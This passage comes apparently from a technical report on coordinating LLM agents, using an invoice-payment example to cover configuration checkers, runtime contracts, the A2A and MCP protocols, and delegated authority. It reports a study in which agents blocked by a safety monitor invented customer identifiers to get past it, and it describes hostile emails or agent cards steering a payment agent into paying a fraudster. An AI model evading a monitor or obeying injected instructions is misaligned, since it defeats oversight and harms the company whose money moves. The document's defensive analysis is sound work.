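The first result is weaker than it sounds, because this system gives everything a language model reads or writes the same type, text. "Query resolved, approved" therefore has the right type for the payment agent. So does the unfinished work that a loop returns when it reaches its limit. A developer can add conditions, such as a required format, but the system has to check those during the run. Liu also derives a maximum cost for each run. Liu counts one paid call per round in the proof but two in the tests, one to the model and one to a tool, so a careful budget would be double the derived figure.

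Liu built a checker from these rules and ran it on 835 configuration files from public repositories. Of these files, 94.1% did not define a complete agent by themselves. Most often they listed no tool for ending the work or had no instructions for the model. Liu points out that an agent with an incomplete file is not necessarily broken, because the program's code may supply the missing part. In a sample of 50 reported errors, 27 were genuine, and in the other 23 the code or the settings supplied what the file lacked. When the checker could also read the Python code, 27 of the 28 errors it still reported were genuine.

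Most of the missing stopping rules had similar explanations. Of the 483 files without a tool for ending the work, 300 used toolkits that end it automatically and 95 set a maximum number of steps. The remaining 88, about one in ten of all the files, had no visible way to stop.

Liu's figure of nearly half for configurations split between a file and the code is a share of the sampled errors, though Liu presents it as a share of all configurations. Only 45 of the files were classed as multi-agent, so the study provides little evidence about interfaces between agents. It does show that someone who reviews only the configuration file can miss much of what an agent will do. Microsoft's declarative workflows reduce this problem by specifying in one file how agents coordinate, how the shared state changes, and when a person steps in.

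Other software checks the routes between agents. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts the graph of permitted steps from systems built with LangGraph, Google's toolkit and two others. Of the 18 workflows tested, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring a person's approval. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. AgentProof works only if the developer sets the graph in advance, so it suits the invoice pipeline better than a group of agents that choose their own partners.

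### Enforcing a contract during the run

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, place a checking program between an agent and its tools. Their contracts can restrict the order of calls, the number of calls and the values in them. One example requires an approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42, so the program blocks the agent if it proposes a refund of $50. The program also keeps track of earlier calls, so it can catch a sequence that breaks the contract even when each call would be acceptable by itself. It reports whether the agent broke its guarantee or its surroundings broke an assumption, so the company running the agent knows which side to fix.

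If a contract sets no deadline for a duty, the program checking it can report a violation only when the session ends. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow each payment, a missing one could still arrive at any time before then. A payment system that runs continuously never reaches that point, so its contract needs a deadline.

Xiao and colleagues tested the program on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. The written procedures permitted some tasks and prohibited others.

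| How the agent received the rules | Permitted tasks completed | Prohibited tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judged each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts enforced by a program | 90% | 98% |

The advantage of contracts grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, an agent with the rules in its prompt completed 18% of what it was allowed to do, while the agent under contracts completed all of it. With a weaker model, putting the rules in the prompt blocked 45% of the prohibited tasks, while contracts still blocked 98%.

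The 98% measures how well the program enforces rules that are already written down, because the researchers built the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures. When they replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which 23 models had broken the rules, the contracts caught about 75% of them. The researchers attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in what the contracts covered. Two of the three authors work for the company whose software they built on.

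Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues review a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents running on two open-weight models. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, they invented customer identifiers to get past it. The program that Xiao and colleagues built gives the agent the contract it broke and, where possible, a next step, such as checking the refund policy first. This feedback may explain part of the difference in results between the two studies, though their models and tasks also differed. In the invoice system, a payment agent that learns only that the bank refused an account might try another one, so the refusal message should include an instruction to stop and report to an employee.

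Xiao and colleagues leave contracts that span several agents to future work. The company can still use their approach on its payment handoff, because in many toolkits a handoff is itself a tool call. A program can check the fields of that call before the payment agent receives anything.

### Why no method covers every system

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no general method for verifying systems with arbitrary topologies. The two studies of multi-agent systems they covered each treated the whole system as a single machine with a limited set of states. A later check found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed, but there are also mathematical reasons to doubt that a general method exists.

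One difficulty is that the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in 1,000 states, three agents have up to a billion joint states and ten have up to 10^30. A harder question is what a group of agents could bring about by acting together. Dantas and colleagues cite a proof that this is undecidable when the agents remember everything they have observed but cannot fully see each other's state, which means that no program can give the right answer for every such system.

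This rules out a universal checker for such questions, but the company can still check its own system. With three agents, a fixed order and one type of message at each handoff, a program can list every route an invoice can take and confirm that each one passes through the ledger agent's checks. The company would lose this option if it let the agents message each other freely in ordinary prose. This is a reason to restrict the topology wherever money is involved, even if a freer one would handle unusual invoices better.

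### Did the summary keep what matters?

A message can satisfy every formal rule and still mislead the receiver. The table shows what ordinary software can check in the payment handoff and what depends on the message's meaning.

| Ordinary software can check | Depends on meaning |
|---|---|
| The amount is a number with a currency | The amount is the one both sides agreed to |
| Each source link opens an existing record | The record supports the statement next to it |
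| An approval came before the transfer | The person approving knew about the short delivery |
| The list of doubts is present | The list includes every doubt that matters |

The simplest remedy is to summarise less. Microsoft recommends never summarising raw data more than once, and passing specific structured outputs instead. In the supplier example, the company can copy word for word the sentence in which the supplier accepts the reduced payment, and link it to the email. The ledger agent can still distort the meaning by choosing the wrong sentence, but later agents cannot distort it further.

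The company can also require the ledger agent to answer questions about details it is likely to omit. A required field labeled "Did anyone attach a condition, and if so, in what words?" makes a summary less likely to drop a manager's reservation, as most summaries did in the workflow that Ma and colleagues studied. Software can confirm that the field contains an answer, but not that the answer is right.

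A second agent can check the answers against the original email and delivery note. It answers the same questions from those documents without seeing the ledger agent's message. Ordinary software then compares the two sets of answers, and any disagreement stops the payment. This check catches lost information only if the questions cover it, and two copies of one model may misread the same sentence in the same way.

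Like the reader agent, the second agent reads strangers' emails, so it should have no access to the bank. The payment agent should receive the result of the comparison, not the email. Restricting the answers to amounts, dates and fixed choices makes it harder for an attacker to pass instructions along, though a hostile email could still cause a wrong answer.

For large payments, an employee can read the original before approving the transfer. For the rest, the company can check a random sample. If employees compare 300 randomly chosen messages with their sources and find no important omissions, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such messages omit something important. That estimate assumes the employees notice every omission, and it no longer applies once the company changes the model or the prompt, or starts receiving a different kind of invoice.

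## Protocols for agents from different makers

The company can rewrite either side of a handoff between its own agents, but it can't rewrite a supplier's agent. The two companies need a *protocol*, a shared set of messaging rules that neither company wrote specifically for the other. The most prominent protocol for agents today is Agent2Agent (A2A), but computer scientists had already written several by the end of the 1990s. They disagreed about how to define a message's meaning, a question that A2A mostly leaves open.

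### What the older standards covered

In 1980 Reid Smith published the *contract net*, a protocol for sharing work among networked computers. A manager announces a task, stating who is eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Other machines send bids, the manager awards the contract, and the winner reports back. The winner may also subcontract part of the job. A company could use the same steps to order printer paper from whichever supplier's agent makes the best offer. The protocol relies on bidders to describe themselves truthfully, which is more reasonable when one laboratory owns all the machines.

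KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of research funded by the US defence agency DARPA in the early 1990s. It separates a message's content from its purpose. Each message starts with a *performative*, a word such as "ask-one", "tell" or "subscribe" that states the purpose. Other fields name the sender, the receiver, the language of the content and the *ontology*, the vocabulary that defines its terms. KQML also provides for facilitators, agents that keep track of what other agents offer and direct requests to them.

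The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body founded in 1996, went further. Its agent communication language has 22 types of message, and its other specifications cover directories, message transport and standard conversations, including a version of the contract net. FIPA also defined each type of message formally, in terms of what the sender believes and intends. In simplified notation, agent i may *inform* agent j of a statement φ only if

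B(i, φ) ∧ ¬B(i, V(j, φ)).

B(i, φ) means that i believes φ, and V(j, φ) means that j already has a view on whether φ is true. So i may inform j of φ only if i believes φ and doesn't think j already has a view on it. The intended effect is B(j, φ), that j comes to believe φ too.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Munindar Singh criticized this kind of definition in a 1998 article, *Agent Communication Languages*. Suppose the supplier's agent tells the ledger agent that a credit note is coming. To check whether it followed FIPA's rule, the company would have to know whether the agent believed what it said. The message looks the same whether the agent is truthful, mistaken or lying, and the supplier won't let the company inspect the agent's program. A standard is of little use between companies if neither can tell when the other has broken it. Singh also observed that agents from different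 vendors, and even from different research projects, still could not communicate with each other.

Definitions based on belief can help a single team that builds all the agents and can look inside them. The objection to these definitions is stronger for language models than it was for agents in 1998, because even a model's owner can't simply read off what it believes.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result, as in

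C(supplier, company, the company sends warehouse note 52, the supplier issues a credit note for 500 euros by 31 March).

The supplier's agent creates this commitment by making the offer. Once the company sends the warehouse note, the supplier owes the credit note unconditionally. The supplier discharges the commitment if it issues the credit note by 31 March and breaks it if it doesn't. An arbitrator can tell which happened from the messages and the accounts, without knowing how either agent works. A statement of fact can also count as a commitment that the statement is true.

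Commitments work only if both sides have records that agree on whether the warehouse note arrived, every promise has a deadline, and the supplier's agent has the authority to bind the supplier. Even then, recording a broken promise doesn't produce the credit note, so the companies still need a contract that a court can enforce.

### One question to a supplier's agent

In the earlier example of invoice 2031, the company agreed to pay 4,300 euros instead of 4,800, and the supplier still owes a credit note for the difference. The ledger agent asks the supplier's agent for the credit note using version 1.0 of A2A, whose rules are in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. In A2A's terms, the ledger agent is the *client* and the supplier's agent is the *remote agent*.

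The ledger agent first has to find the supplier's agent. An A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that describes it, at a fixed location on its owner's web domain. The ledger agent can also get the card from a catalogue, or the company can enter it by hand. The company should take the domain from its own supplier list rather than from an email, because a fraudster's email could direct the ledger agent to a valid card for the fraudster's own agent.

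The card gives the agent's name, its skills with example requests, the formats it handles and the accepted ways to log in. It also lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, each with a protocol version and one of three standard ways to encode messages. The client uses the first one it supports. The supplier can sign its card cryptographically so that clients can detect tampering. The signature may include a link to the key that verifies it, but a forger can supply both the signature and the key, so the company needs to get the key from somewhere it already trusts.

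Next, the ledger agent logs in with credentials that the two companies arranged outside the protocol, and sends a message. A message has a unique identifier and one or more *parts*, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. One part might contain the question in ordinary words, and another might contain the invoice number, the order number and the amount as separate fields.

The supplier's agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For longer work, it opens a *task*, a record with its own identifier and current state.

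| State | What it means | In this query |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the request | The supplier's agent confirms receipt |
| Working | Work is in progress | It searches the supplier's accounts |
| Input required | The task waits for information from the client | It needs the number of the warehouse note |
| Authorisation required | The task waits for someone to grant access | It needs permission to open the haulier's delivery record |
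| Completed | The task ended successfully | The credit note is ready |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | The supplier's database broke down |
| Cancelled | The task ended before completion | The company withdrew the question |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | It does not handle credit notes |

Suppose the supplier's agent can't match the claim to a delivery. It changes the task's state to "input required" and asks for the warehouse note. The ledger agent replies with note 52 and the task's identifier, and the work continues. When the credit note is ready, the supplier's agent attaches it to the task as an *artifact*, A2A's term for an output, and marks the task completed. The artifact might hold the credit note as a PDF, along with the amount, currency and date as structured data. A task that has ended accepts no more messages. If the credit note turns out to be for 50 euros,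 the ledger agent has to open a new task, which it can link to the old one through a shared conversation identifier.

The ledger agent can track the task by periodically asking for its state, by giving the supplier's agent an address for notifications, or by *streaming*, keeping a connection open for updates. A stream begins with the task as it stands, then delivers changes of state and pieces of the output in order, and closes when the task ends. If the connection drops, the ledger agent may miss some messages, and the A2A specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information. Notifications can arrive twice, so the company's software has to recognise duplicates.

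A2A distinguishes failed tasks from errors. A task ends as "failed" if the supplier's agent took it on and something went wrong. An *error* means that the agent could not accept the request, for instance because the client used an unsupported version or sent a type of file the agent can't read. The "not found" error is deliberately vague. If the ledger agent asks about another customer's task, it should get the same reply as for a task that doesn't exist, so that it learns nothing about the supplier's other business.

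The specification is inconsistent about how long a client waits for the first reply. Its description of the send operation requires the remote agent to reply immediately, but under its list of settings, the reply waits by default until the task has ended or paused. A ledger agent built on the first reading might assume its message was lost and send the question again. The supplier's agent may use the message identifier to detect the duplicate, but it doesn't have to. A duplicate request does little harm if it is for a credit note, but could be expensive if it is an order for goods.

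### From Google's project to a shared standard

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. In August IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls it the first stable version, ready for production use. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), the stable version in November was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was close to release.

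Ghumare writes in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that almost everything in A2A guides from 2025, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details. The location of the agent card changed in July 2025, and version 1.0 changed how the card lists addresses and how messages label their contents. The second part of the guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, reports that the official JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification.

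During such a transition, some agents use the old rules and others the new ones. A request that names no version counts as version 0.3, so the client that sent it gets the old rules or an error. An agent can avoid much of this mismatch by offering both versions side by side, which the official Python toolkit supports.

### Agents that look like tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Dubach explains in *MCP vs A2A in 2026* that an application running a model connects through a client to MCP servers, which offer tools, data sources or other context. If the company builds one MCP server for its accounts, every compatible agent can use it without a custom connection. The ledger agent might call a search tool with an order number and get back the matching rows.

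The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026) includes a test from Rachel Neriya Schifter of the data company Eon, who distinguishes MCP from A2A by which side interprets the request. This is more useful than the usual summary, that MCP connects an agent to a tool and A2A connects an agent to another agent. An MCP server returns data and leaves the caller to interpret it, whereas an agent behind A2A decides what the question means, for example which tables to combine or how to define an "active customer". Suppose the ledger agent needs to know whether a delivery under order 884 was short. It can get all the deliveries from an MCP server and judge that itself, but if it asks the supplier's agent, it accepts the supplier's definition of "short".

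The boundary between MCP and A2A is not strict. An MCP tool can have a whole agent behind it, and the caller may not be able to tell. Eon turns each A2A agent card into a tool that its main agent can call. Rijo says the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical body, use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries. In November 2025, MCP gained experimental support for long-running tasks, which brought it closer to A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *56 things we learned from MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru* describes a later release candidate that takes MCP in another direction, towards stateless operation, in which a server doesn't have to remember earlier requests.

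In The Information's *Panel Recap*, Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud says that MCP works well for a developer or department with full access to the data and tools, and that A2A is for crossing the divisions between them. A supplier that only wants to let customers look up whether it has received a payment could therefore offer an MCP tool with fixed inputs and outputs, which would also be easier to check than a conversation with an agent. A2A makes more sense for the credit note, because the supplier's agent may need to ask a question before answering.

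### Other proposals and the standards bodies

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other protocols, three of which share the abbreviation ACP. Some compete with part of what A2A does, and others do something different.

| Proposal | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Communication Protocol | Messages between agents | Merged into A2A in August 2025 |
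| AGNTCY | Finding agents and establishing their identity | A Linux Foundation project that began at Cisco |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | Finding agents and tools | Launched in summer 2026 by authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face |
| Agent Network Protocol | A separate set of protocols for networks of agents | Developed independently of A2A |
| Agent Transport Protocol (AGTP) | Carrying agents' messages without HTTP, the web's standard protocol | A proposal |
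| Agent Client Protocol | Connecting coding agents to code editors | In use for a different job |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Purchases made through agents | From OpenAI and Stripe, for a different job |

David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described this to Branscombe as a "land grab". Control of discovery is attractive because whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. A2A leaves room for such proposals because it allows catalogues of agent cards but, as Rijo notes, doesn't define a standard way to search one.

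The traditional standards bodies are at an earlier stage. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocol* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) sets out what an agent protocol should do. It is a personal draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols. Anyone can submit such a draft, and no part of the IETF has adopted this one, which is dated July 2026 and expires in January 2027.

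A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has worked on agent protocols since 2025, but reports from community groups are not W3C standards. The US standards institute, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and research on agents' security and identity. So far, the protocols that companies can use come from projects that technology firms started.

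### How many companies use A2A?

The announcements suggest wide adoption. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) adds that A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud platforms. But organisations can back a protocol without using it for real work, and cloud customers can ignore the A2A support in their platforms.

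Counts of use are much lower. In November 2026, Rijo reported that 5 out of 22 AI firms used A2A. That figure comes from a picture caption and depends on which firms are in the sample and what counts as use, so it's only a rough indication. Such figures still matter to a company choosing a protocol, because a protocol is worth little if the company's partners don't use it.

Another approach is to look for agent cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) probed every reachable host in a catalogue of 22,341 entries and found cards from 65 organisations, or about 0.3%. A client that followed the specification could read only ten of those cards. One common mistake was to give capabilities as a list where the specification requires a different data structure. The ten organisations with correct cards scored lower on the general quality of their programming interfaces than 41 with faulty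 ones. API Evangelist's explanation is that the better-run organisations adopted A2A early and have had no warning since that their cards are out of date. A web server delivers a faulty card the same way it delivers a correct one, and the owner may never hear from clients that couldn't read it.

*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* later counted 421 providers with a card, of which 258 passed its checks. The two counts come from connected projects and probably differ in coverage, so the increase doesn't measure growth. The pass rate is also unreliable, because the checks haven't kept up with the format and treat a field required by version 1.0 as an error.

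None of these counts measures how much work A2A agents do. An agent with a public card may receive no requests, and two business partners can exchange thousands of messages through agents whose cards they never publish.

### What Eon found in production

Eon does use the protocol. Its assistant, Buzz, answers questions using customers' cloud inventories, sales records, support requests and call transcripts. A main agent chooses a specialist, passes the question on and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside the same service, where Schifter considers an ordinary function call enough of a boundary.

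Three kinds of specialist had to run separately from Buzz. One diagnoses faults and holds passwords that Buzz shouldn't have. Another manages the definitions of a customer's data, and Eon updates it on a different schedule from Buzz. The third kind is agents that customers build themselves. Eon could have written its own connection for each of the first two, but not for the customers' agents, whose code it would never see.

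The agent card turned out to be the most useful part of A2A. After a customer's administrator enters an address and a password, Buzz reads the card and can send the next question to the new agent. Eon added a setting that prevents Buzz from choosing an agent automatically but still lets users call it by name. Eon also checks every address a customer enters, to stop anyone from using Buzz to reach systems inside Eon's network.

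Two things were missing, the first being the identity of the person asking. In Eon's system, the right answer can depend on who asks, because different teams and regions define "active customer" differently. A2A lets one system log in to another but has no standard field for the person on whose behalf it is asking. Eon put the user's name into the conversation identifier, and the receiving agent extracts it. Eon can do this because it controls both ends. A2A version 1.0 advises clients not to make up their own identifiers unless they know how the other side will handle them. The supplier in the invoice example has the same problem, because its agent can verify that a request comes from the company but not which employee wanted the information.

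The second gap was provenance, which Schifter calls the biggest problem Eon faced. If Buzz reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague who wants to check that number has to know where it came from. A2A had no standard place for enough of this information, so Eon wrote its own extension to carry it.

Schifter would choose A2A again, mainly because customers can add agents without Eon changing its code. The article appeared on the website of the foundation that hosts A2A, so its criticisms are more informative than its recommendation. It also describes only one company's experience with version 0.3 of the protocol, though version 1.0 has no standard field for the asker either.

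### Is a common protocol needed yet?

Supporters of a common protocol argue that it avoids the work of connecting agents in pairs. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the aim as sparing businesses from building custom connections between agents from different providers. If 40 companies each deal with the same 60 suppliers, they need 40 × 60 = 2,400 separate connections. With a shared protocol, each of the 100 firms implements it once. The case is strongest where neither side can see or change the other's agent, as with Eon's customers. Waiting also adds work, because a company will have to maintain or replace every custom connection it builds in the meantime.

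The opposing view is that most multi-agent work still runs inside one system and so rarely needs a common protocol. The evidence is indirect but fairly consistent. Eon, which likes A2A, calls about twenty of its specialists through ordinary function calls, and public agent cards are rare. Inside one company, a toolkit's own interfaces are simpler and have fewer parts that can break, and the company can change both sides of an interface whenever it wants.

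The A2A standard is also unfinished. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation was still planning an interoperability specification, work on catalogues and better testing. A company that adopts A2A now may have to rewrite parts of its connection later, as early users did when version 1.0 came out.

Both views can be right, since they mostly concern different connections. The invoice company has no reason to put A2A between its own ledger and payment agents. With a single supplier, a custom connection or an existing invoicing service may be cheaper. A2A becomes worthwhile when many suppliers offer agents and the questions need some back and forth. Even then, the company can confine the protocol to one program that translates between A2A and its own message format. If another protocol becomes the standard, the company has to replace only that program.

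### What the two companies still have to agree

A2A specifies how the ledger agent finds the supplier's agent, how the two format their messages and how they track a task. The supplier's agent can follow all these rules and still send a useless or false answer.

A2A defines the *meaning* of messages less precisely than FIPA's language did. An A2A message records which side sent it but has no performative, so "We will credit 500 euros" could be a promise, a forecast or a draft, and the ledger agent's model has to infer which. This avoids Singh's objection, because A2A makes no rules about beliefs, but it leaves the company without a clear commitment to hold the supplier to. The two companies can fix this by agreeing on a structured part that states who owes what, on what condition and by when. A2A allows such extensions, but they work only if both sides support them. For routine documents,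 the companies can use existing definitions, such as the European standard EN 16931, which defines the contents of an electronic invoice.

An agent card also doesn't prove that an agent is competent, because the agent's owner writes it. At Eon, Buzz chooses agents based on the descriptions on their cards, so an agent with an exaggerated description would get more work. Gao and colleagues found that models choose poorly among other models even when given descriptions of those models' strengths. Cards are also a security risk, since their text enters the calling agent's context and could contain hostile instructions. Before relying on a supplier's agent, the company could test it on a few old invoices, using questions whose answers the company already knows.

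The protocol also doesn't establish honesty. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article, Kevin Paige of the security company C1.ai compares MCP and A2A to dial tones that connect agents without settling who may make the call. In the same article, Barr Moses of the data company Monte Carlo warns against treating them as a layer of trust, because by themselves they might produce bad answers faster. Both work for firms that sell controls of this kind, but the A2A specification supports Paige's point, since it leaves each agent's owner to decide who may do what.

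The status "completed" is likewise only a report by the supplier's agent on its own work. The specification doesn't require a completed task to include any artifact, so the agent could mark the credit note task completed and attach nothing. The ledger agent should close the query only once the company has the credit note and has checked that it is for 500 euros.

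## Limiting and tracing delegated authority

A2A leaves each owner to decide what its agents may do, but authority can still extend further than anyone intended when agents act for one another. Suppose someone with no authority over the company's money emails a request to pay invoice 2031 today, into a new bank account. The reader agent passes the request on with the invoice, the ledger agent repeats it in its note, and the payment agent treats the note as an instruction from a fellow agent. The payment agent then uses its own authority to do what the sender wanted, and the bank receives a transfer order with the company's genuine credentials.

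Security researchers call a program a *confused deputy* when it uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the case of a compiler that had permission to write in a directory where its operator also kept billing records. A user without that permission gave the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write there, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

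*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the term "confused deputy" for an agent that holds valid credentials but misuses them because outside content has misled it. Stricter credential checks would not help, because the credentials are genuine. A company that uses agents needs to know for whom each agent is acting and where each part of a request came from.

### Information without authority

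The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that information can influence a decision without authorising anything. The supplier's email can provide an amount, and the company's supplier list can provide evidence of which account belongs to the supplier, but neither can approve a payment. Authority comes from a *grant*, which gives an agent part of a person's authority under stated conditions, or from an *approval*, a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step.

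Software can preserve this distinction with *provenance labels*. It tags each value with its source when the value enters the system, and the label stays attached as agents copy the value. The bank connection can then refuse any account number without the label "supplier list". Ordinary software has to attach the labels, because a model could get them wrong.

Labels are harder to maintain when a model writes new text, since anything in its context may have influenced the result. The cautious rule is to give the output the least trusted label among its inputs. But every invoice starts as an email from outside, so under that rule nearly everything in the invoice system would soon count as untrusted.

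*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) uses a *typed release*, a signed exception that lets one value from one source fill one field, within stated bounds. In its finance example, a task may involve amounts of up to 1,000,000 cents, but an amount from an outside source can be at most 20,000 cents. The invoice company could release the amount on an invoice once it matched the order and any approved reduction, but would never release an account number from an email.

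### Five conditions applied to one payment

Zheng and Yang ask when separate safeguards together protect the whole path from request to payment. In their example, one program approves a payment to "merchant 9", and another looks up the merchant's bank account and signs the finished transfer. If the second program inserts the wrong account, its signature is still valid, because a signature proves who produced a message but not that the change they made was correct. A permit issued afterwards also matches the wrong transfer exactly.

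They give conditions under which every payment leaves a verifiable record that can be traced back to an authorised grant. The table applies five of these conditions to payment 7716, the transfer of 4,300 euros for invoice 2031.

| Condition | What it requires | Payment 7716 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | The chain starts with a grant signed by someone entitled to issue it | The head of accounts has signed a grant for payments of up to 5,000 euros each to listed suppliers |
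| Compatible contracts | Each step guarantees what the next step assumes | The ledger agent guarantees an amount that includes tax and matches the order and the approved reduction |
| Preserved context | Security-relevant fields stay the same, or independent evidence supports the change | "Supplier entry 57" becomes an account number only with a signed record from the supplier list |
| No unearned increase in authority | Authority can shrink along the way but grows only through a separate grant | The words "urgent, approved" in a note do not raise the 5,000-euro limit |
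| Approval tied to the exact action | The permit covers one fully specified action | A different amount, account or invoice needs a new permit |

The fourth condition prevents the accident with the email. Let A(i) be the set of actions that the chain permits after step i. If

A(i+1) ⊆ A(i)

at every ordinary step, then after n steps A(n) ⊆ A(0). However often agents summarise or forward a request, they can't add an action that the original grant did not permit.

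Zheng and Yang's proof requires two more conditions. Just before the money moves, the bank connection has to check again that the grant is still valid and that nobody has already used the permit. Every route to the bank also has to pass through this check, because an old payment script that a department still runs could bypass it and make the other protections useless. Even if both conditions hold, the grants may still be unsafe together, which the company can check separately with the closure computation described earlier.

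In tests of the full prototype, none of 2,560 attacks caused harm. The attacks covered 32 kinds of fault in four settings, including payments and software deployment, with 20 variations of each. The prototype also completed all 700 legitimate tasks. Some other tasks contained an unchecked outside value, and it referred all 200 of these to a person. The strongest incomplete version checked the request early and tied the final permit to an exact action, but did not check changes in between. It let 65.6% of the attacks through.

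These figures are weak evidence about real attacks. The test used no language model, and the researchers wrote both the faults and the defences. The 20 variations added almost no information, because each version stopped either all or none of them. The 65.6% is 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, so a different list of faults would have given a different percentage. Zheng and Yang, who founded the company that publishes the software, describe the test as a check that the prototype follows its own rules.

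The results from removing one safeguard at a time are more useful to a builder. Without the labels on individual fields, 24 of the 128 combinations caused harm again. Removing the contract checks gave the same number, as did leaving one route unguarded. Removing the rule against increases in authority let no harmful combinations through, because other checks caught the same faults.

The scheme preserves facts but does not check whether they are true. The payment can satisfy every condition and still be wrong if the purchasing department approved the wrong reduction or the supplier list already contains a fraudulent account.

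### What a delegation should contain

Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to data held by another. For example, a calendar can read a traveller's flight times from an airline. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Agents often act when no person is present and pass authority on more than once. If developers use OAuth unchanged, the agent either reuses the person's own login or holds a broad, permanent key, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

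*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked *tokens*, which are signed digital statements. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to both and records what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. A bank could then verify that it is dealing with an agent, which user the agent represents and what that user allowed. The delegation token would also carry the asker's identity, which Eon had to put in a field meant for something else.

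A delegation for the payment agent could be written as

D = (head of accounts, payment agent, transfers to listed suppliers, 5,000 euros each, 1 March, 31 March).

In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user named Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The delegation expires at the second time without anyone having to cancel it. Alice's ownership of the agent is recorded separately, so it remains clear who is responsible.

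Ordinary language is usually too imprecise to define the scope, since two readers may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's words into fixed rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. The same approach works between agents. If a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for figures, the accounting agent first replies with its interpretation of the limits, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one year's transactions. The user or the project-management agent then approves it.

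Tomašev and colleagues want an agent that delegates part of a task to pass on only the permissions that part needs. Some existing types of token support this, because each holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. Applied strictly, the rule shows a mistake in the invoice system. The company told the ledger agent to pass invoices on for payment, but an agent can only delegate authority it has, and the ledger agent should have none over the bank. The payment agent's authority should come directly from the head of accounts, on condition that the ledger agent's check succeeded. The payment agent can then treat the ledger agent's message as evidence that the check succeeded, rather than as an order.

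Narrowing each delegation doesn't limit total spending. The service agents described earlier made separate payments that together exceeded the company's cap. The bank connection therefore has to keep one running total of all payments made under the original grant.

The chain also has to be verifiable from end to end. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. If the company can't verify a supplier's agent, it should treat whatever that agent sends as information only.

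### The state of the standards

No finished standard covers all of this yet. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and A2A standardise how agents log in and some broad permissions, but not limits on individual operations. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al.). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. The announcement still describes NIST's project to demonstrate the technology as planned. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

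An IETF working group adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which builds on OAuth and other existing standards, and has since replaced it with a draft of its own. In June 2026 the IETF group responsible for OAuth formally took on the case of agents acting for users. Individuals have also written several dozen drafts that cover parts of the problem. One of them, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), notes that no standard record yet exists of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain of delegation.

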